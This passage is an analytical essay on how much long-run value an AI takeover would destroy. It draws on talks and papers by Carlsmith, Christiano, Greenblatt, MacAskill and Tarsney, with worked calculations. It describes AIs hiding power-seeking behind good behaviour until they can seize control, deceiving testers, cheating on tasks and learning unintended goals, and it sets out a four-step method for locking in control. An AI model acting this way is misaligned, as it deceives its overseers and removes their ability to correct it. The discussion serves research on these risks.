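In a December 2025 talk on whether safe AIs need human-like motives, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, found evidence both for and against the idea that AIs have alien motives. Developers build models from human writing, so training can draw on human ideas of goodness. By contrast, evolution could never make animals want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of doing so. Researchers who look inside models find many features that people can understand, and it hasn't been very hard to turn models into reasonable assistants. Carlsmith argues that if the many people alarmed by the erratic behavior of Sydney, an early Bing chatbot, counted it as evidence of alien minds, they should count Sydney's better-behaved successors as evidence against.

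Carlsmith described some stranger results. In one, an OpenAI model's written reasoning about whether to cheat on a task repeated phrases such as "they parted illusions" and included speculation about who might be watching. In another, researchers trained a model to write bad code, and it seemed to generalize from this to being a bad character overall. This is an odd way to learn, but the character the model adopts comes from human culture. If AIs are human-like in this way, that could be good or bad news, since human culture includes many villains.

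A commenter on Davidson's note guessed from tests of generosity that Anthropic's Claude was probably more altruistic and cooperative than a typical Western person, and that most other models were about the same as people or slightly worse. But the test scenarios were simulated, and the models had nothing to gain or lose. People also tend to sound more generous than they are.

Later systems may learn from quite different rewards. Davidson warns that a growing share of training will probably consist of tasks that a computer scores, such as writing software. This work rewards a drive to make constant progress and to avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. He thinks AIs with mainly these drives would be more likely to fill the future with something of little value, although he still expects them to keep some concern for people, and expects that concern to produce a good deal of value.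 He suggests training a software agent in a virtual company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers and would sometimes be judged on how it treated them.

Several commenters were less hopeful. One thought Davidson's view would hold if developers trained AIs only on text and a little human feedback, but not if they relied heavily on rewards for results. Another noted that AIs trained by reward often learn a different goal from the intended one. One system meant to identify tumours had learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could recognise that mistake, but the commenter suspected that the mistaken goals of more complex systems would be harder to understand.

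Good behaviour is also weak evidence about the motives of a very capable AI, because an AI that wanted power would have strong reason to behave well until it could take it. An AI clever enough to deceive its testers would undermine the tests we have, and no test can put a model in the position of actually ruling the world. One commenter thought that if an AI plays a kind character in every relevant situation, there is no point in insisting that it isn't really kind, which is fair, but only for situations we can observe. Carlsmith said that researchers had not yet seen models reason that their values were alien and that they should therefore take over. He counted this as some evidence against the more frightening theories, but accepted that it could change within months.

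His central argument was that strange motives needn't lead to disaster. An image classifier may mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still work well on nearly all the pictures people give it. Similarly, an AI with imperfect values might be a safe and useful assistant, as long as nobody makes it the absolute ruler of the universe. This is a good reason to think a takeover is less likely than some people fear, but it gives little reason to expect a good outcome if one happened, because the AI would then be that kind of ruler. As someone in his audience pointed out, two people who agree about everyday matters may disagree completely about which of all possible options is best. Small differences between an AI's values and ours that might be harmless in office work could therefore matter enormously if the AI controlled $10^{13}$ stars.

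### Estimates of relative value

Few people have put numbers on how an AI-run future would compare with a human-run one. Christiano guessed in 2018 that the flourishing of misaligned AIs would recover about 25% of the expected value we would lose by building them. If the loss would otherwise be total, $d$ is 0.75. He was very uncertain, and said more thought could lower the 25% to nothing or raise it above 90%.

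Greenblatt guesses that other humans would achieve between a twentieth and a fifth of the future's value, and misaligned AIs between a hundredth and a twentieth. We earlier paired the high ends of the two ranges, which gave a $d$ of 0.75, and the low ends, which gave 0.8. Without that pairing, $d$ could be anywhere from zero, if both futures are worth a twentieth, to 0.95, if the human-run future is worth a fifth and the AI-run one a hundredth.

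| Source | Central value of $d$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | 0.75 | Below 0.1 to 1 |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 0.75 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.95 |
| Barnett, 2024 | About 0 | Could be positive or negative |

Christiano and Greenblatt may agree by coincidence, and each judged by what they would value after reflection. The estimates also concern different AIs. Christiano considered misaligned AIs in general, Barnett considered the imperfectly aligned ones he expects companies to build, and Greenblatt compared human control with control by AIs that had seized it. If seizing power is a sign of bad values, Christiano's and Barnett's figures for $d$ are probably too low for a takeover.

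## Whether the difference would last

The estimates of $d$ hold the gap between the two futures constant for a billion years, but it might close. AIs that began by running a worthless civilisation could change their aims or lose power to better successors. If that happened after a century, the takeover would have destroyed one ten-millionth of the future, and the deaths of people now alive would be a much larger part of the total harm.

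### How long the loss has to last

Suppose that the AI-run future is worth nothing at first, and that the gap between it and the human-run future then halves every $T$ years. If $T$ is much shorter than a billion years, the loss adds up to

$$\int_0^{10^9} 2^{-t/T}\,dt \approx \frac{T}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,T$$

years' worth of a human-run future. Removing one percentage point of risk saves a hundredth of this, and a ten-year delay costs ten years' worth. The delay therefore pays on long-run grounds when

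$$0.01 \times 1.44\,T > 10, \quad \text{so} \quad T > 693 \text{ years}$$

| Half-life of the gap | Total loss from a takeover | Longest delay worth accepting to remove one point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 144 years' worth | 1.4 years |
| 700 years | 1,010 years' worth | 10 years |
| 10,000 years | 14,400 years' worth | 144 years |
| 1 million years | 1.44 million years' worth | 14,400 years |
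| The gap never closes | 1 billion years' worth | 10 million years |

If the AI-run future starts out half as good as ours instead of worthless, the break-even half-life doubles from 693 years to about 1,400. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that wiped out the whole difference would also give a half-life of 693 years. So if the AI-run future starts out worthless, the delay is worthwhile only if such events happen less than once in a thousand years on average.

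This calculation assumes that a human-run civilisation produces the same value every year. If it spreads among the stars, later years will be worth far more than early ones. Suppose that value per year grows with the cube of time for a million years, roughly as long as it would take to settle the Milky Way at a tenth of the speed of light, and then levels off. Delaying this whole schedule by ten years loses ten years of value at the final, highest rate, while a takeover whose effects fade does most of its harm in the early years, when there is less to lose. The break-even half-life then rises to about 80,000 years. But it falls back to about 700 years if the effects of the delay fade at the same rate as those of the takeover, as they would if the same events erased both.

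### How a civilisation could fix its aims

Few regimes have lasted 700 years, and children rarely share all their parents' values, so even a half-life of 700 years may seem long. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't choose their successors' values, and can't set up institutions that will reliably do what they wanted. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove these limits.

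Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when long-run uncertainty about it drops sharply. A society could go through booms and busts for ever and still be locked in, if we could predict the range it would stay within.

MacAskill retells their main example, in which a government that dominates the world wants a constitution to last indefinitely. It could:

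1. train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AI the power to enforce it, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution;
3. store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time, and have it check that the working AIs, which go on learning, still have the same aims.

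The last step corrects errors. MacAskill compares it to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of relying on judges two centuries later.

AIs that had seized power would already have some of what this requires, because they would be digital and could copy themselves. But an exact copy is no more capable than the original, so AIs that wanted to become more capable would have to make sure that their improved successors kept the same aims. That is the alignment problem, which humans must have failed to solve if there was a takeover. The AIs might fail too, and their aims might drift for several generations before they learned how to prevent it.

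A group that took power could make its hold permanent in stages. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a group that can hold power for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then uses those to secure the next 40. Almost any aim gives a ruler a reason to do this, because losing power usually means the aim goes unmet.

Humans could use the same tools. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers could also design citizens who would never want to rebel, and people could edit their own minds so that no evidence would weaken their faith. Humans might therefore lock in a terrible future, which lowers the expected value of a human-run future. But if AIs locked in a worthless future, the difference would last as long as the human future stayed better on average, even if humans kept arguing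 and changing course.

All of this shows that lasting control is possible, but not that it is likely. MacAskill expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in the future's value, and he attributes most of that reduction to things other than human extinction or AIs taking power. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky picked lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested on some informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody has tested any of these mechanisms over even a decade.

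Some people think that only extinction has predictable effects on the distant future, because the effects of everything else fade. MacAskill also argues that they can't consistently treat a takeover as an astronomical loss, since the AIs would probably go on to build a civilisation. If they make an exception for takeover, they need to explain why its effects would last when those of, say, American or Chinese dominance would not. They could say that any two human futures are much more alike than a human future and an AI one, but MacAskill thinks human futures also differ enormously in value.

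### Events that would erase the difference

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the most developed model of fading effects in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He asks whether our ability to predict the future shrinks faster than the future's importance grows as we look further ahead. One reason for pessimism is that experts' political forecasts get worse within a few years. Another is that it is hard to find anyone who correctly foresaw the effects of their actions centuries ahead.

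Tarsney considers an attempt to put the world into a better state. For this to matter in the long run, the better state has to last if we reach it, and the worse state has to last if we don't. He models anything that could end either state as an "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters which state the world started in. In his model, these events arrive at a constant yearly rate $r$, which acts like a discount rate on the distant future.

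A later event could erase the difference between a future with an AI takeover and one without. Humans who avoided one takeover might lose control to AIs 300 years later, or destroy themselves in a war. If AIs did take over, other AIs with better aims might overthrow them. Preventing a takeover is worth much less if it only postpones one, so a delay is worth more if it gives people time to solve alignment for good.

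Tarsney's example compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by $2 \times 10^{-14}$, a figure he chose to be very cautious. If humans eventually settle space, the research does more good when $r$ is below about 0.000135 a year (a half-life of about 5,000 years). If they stay on Earth, $r$ has to be below about 0.000000012 a year (a half-life of about 58 million years).

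The ten-year delay passes at a much higher rate, 0.001 a year, because it removes a whole percentage point of risk. The two cases aren't directly comparable, since the delay gives up ten years of the future instead of a million dollars. But on Tarsney's figures, the answer depends heavily on $r$. He thinks $r$ is probably below 0.01 a year and can't rule out $10^{-20}$. The delay passes easily across almost all of that range, failing only at the top.

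We also shouldn't pick a single value of $r$. Suppose we are 99% sure that the gap would halve every 100 years and think there is a 1% chance that it would never close. The expected loss is

$$0.99 \times 144 + 0.01 \times 10^9 \approx 10 \text{ million years' worth}$$

Nearly all of it comes from the 1%. Similarly, Tarsney finds that fairly small chances of a very stable future are enough to favour the research. Even if someone put the chance that humans ever settle space at only one in 1,000, and the chance that $r$ would then be a millionth or less also at one in 1,000, the research would still do at least 47 times as much good in expectation as the health programmes.

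He is uneasy about this result because it can depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. This worry about fanaticism applies to the ten-year delay only if lasting effects are extremely unlikely.

### Whether competition would shape both futures

The difference between a human future and an AI future could also disappear because nobody, human or AI, controlled how civilisation developed. Farming probably spread partly because farmers could feed more children on the same land than foragers, whether or not farming made anyone's life better. If similar pressures shaped the far future, the beings that multiplied fastest would crowd out those that spent their resources on art or happiness. This would happen under humans as well as AIs, and the two civilisations might look much the same after 10,000 years.

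In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill count this among the main obstacles to a good future. If we should expect it, a takeover would make little difference to the value of the long-run future, because we would have lost most of that value anyway.

But a single group of AIs that had taken over could end competition by suppressing its rivals, and so could a world government run by humans. Competition could also stop without any central power if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever settled a star first could keep it indefinitely and use it as they liked. MacAskill argues that this could happen surprisingly soon after AI starts to improve rapidly, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output might be enough to send small probes to every star in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

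A race of this kind would reward speed, which is compatible with almost any aim. Settlers who wanted to create happy lives would have as much reason to hurry as settlers who wanted to build warehouses, and both could pursue those aims once they had arrived. Economic competition, similarly, would favor patience rather than kindness. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, people who care about the distant future will tend to save more and so end up owning more, but an AI with worthless aims could be just as patient.

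Competition would erase the difference only if it were fierce, lasted a very long time, and left the winners no spare resources. Any lasting monopoly or stable division of territory would preserve the differences that existed when it began.

### Whether reflection leads to the same values

A more hopeful possibility is that AIs might think about ethics and arrive at the values that wise humans would reach. The gap would then close because the AI-run future got better. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed something like this even about dictators, expecting them to work out what was good and then do it.

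They think that is unlikely. People today agree about the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement will weaken as technology lets people pursue their final aims more directly. Someone who wants the most pleasure possible might end up in an undifferentiated state of bliss, which would look like a waste to someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

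Their main argument depends on whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, very different minds might all discover them. But those facts might seem strange or even repellent, and knowing them might not move anyone to act on them. If it did, anyone who wanted to keep their present aims would have a reason not to learn them. An AI that wanted to make paperclips could decline to study ethics for the same reason that some people avoid hearing about charities.

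If there are no such facts, nothing leads different minds to the same values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, as the two civilisations in Greenblatt's example do.

That reasoning also makes human control look worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human preferences are strong enough to bring *people* to the same view. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their essay, MacAskill writes that we are very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default. In an earlier book, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%.

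A low figure for humans reduces the amount at stake, but not necessarily $d$. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main hope for a human-run future is trade between people with different values, of the kind Greenblatt described. They warn that this requires at least some people with good values to hold power, which is less likely when power is concentrated. A takeover by AIs with a single set of aims would be an extreme case of concentrated power, since there would be nobody left to trade with. Trade is also risky, because a group could threaten to create things that others find terrible, and carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of the good.

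Convergence would have to be almost certain to make the ten-year delay a bad bet on long-run grounds. Suppose $d$ would otherwise be 0.8, and there is a 30% chance that the AIs would quickly come to share the values that humans would reach. Then $d$ falls to 0.56, which is still high enough to justify the delay on those grounds.

### If others would settle the same stars

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the stars stay empty if we don't settle them. Someone else might settle them instead. MacAskill puts the chance that aliens would eventually occupy our part of the universe at around 50%. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would build a civilisation within the hundreds of millions of years available. Taking both chances as 50%, and assuming they are independent, somebody would replace us with a probability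 of

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

If these replacements did as well as humans, the loss from our extinction would be only a quarter of what Bostrom's reasoning suggests. If they did more than a third better, extinction would be a gain in the long run.

These are one person's judgements on a question nobody knows much about. Tarsney cites a 2018 analysis by Anders Sandberg and colleagues, who combined published estimates of the steps needed for intelligent life to arise. They found that plausible rates at which civilisations appear in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so we could have neighbours in many nearby galaxies or be alone in all the space we could ever reach. Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume that replacements from Earth and space combined would arrive at most once every million years. Even at that rate, extinction would leave our region empty for a million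 years on average, which is a vast loss but only a thousandth of a billion-year future.

An asteroid that ended all complex life on Earth would leave the stars free for aliens. AIs that killed us and then expanded without making anything of value, as in outcome (c), would destroy our future and also keep out anyone who might have taken our place. Suppose that a human-run future is worth 1, and that there is a 50% chance that equally good aliens would fill an empty region without much delay. The expected loss is then 0.5 from the asteroid and 1 from the AI takeover, so the takeover is twice as bad.

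This affects which takeovers count as existential catastrophes. Greaves's definition compares an event with human extinction, and here extinction leaves a future worth 0.5 instead of nothing. A takeover with a $d$ of 0.5 is therefore as bad as the asteroid and meets even the 90% threshold, although it would not have met it in an otherwise empty universe.

However, aliens do not make much difference to the choice between humans and AIs. A human-run civilisation would probably settle the same stars and keep aliens out of them too, so $d$ stays roughly the same whether or not aliens are coming. It would change if humans were more willing than AIs to leave room for younger civilisations. It would also change if aliens powerful enough to displace either humans or AIs arrived early, because the difference between human and AI control would end at that point.
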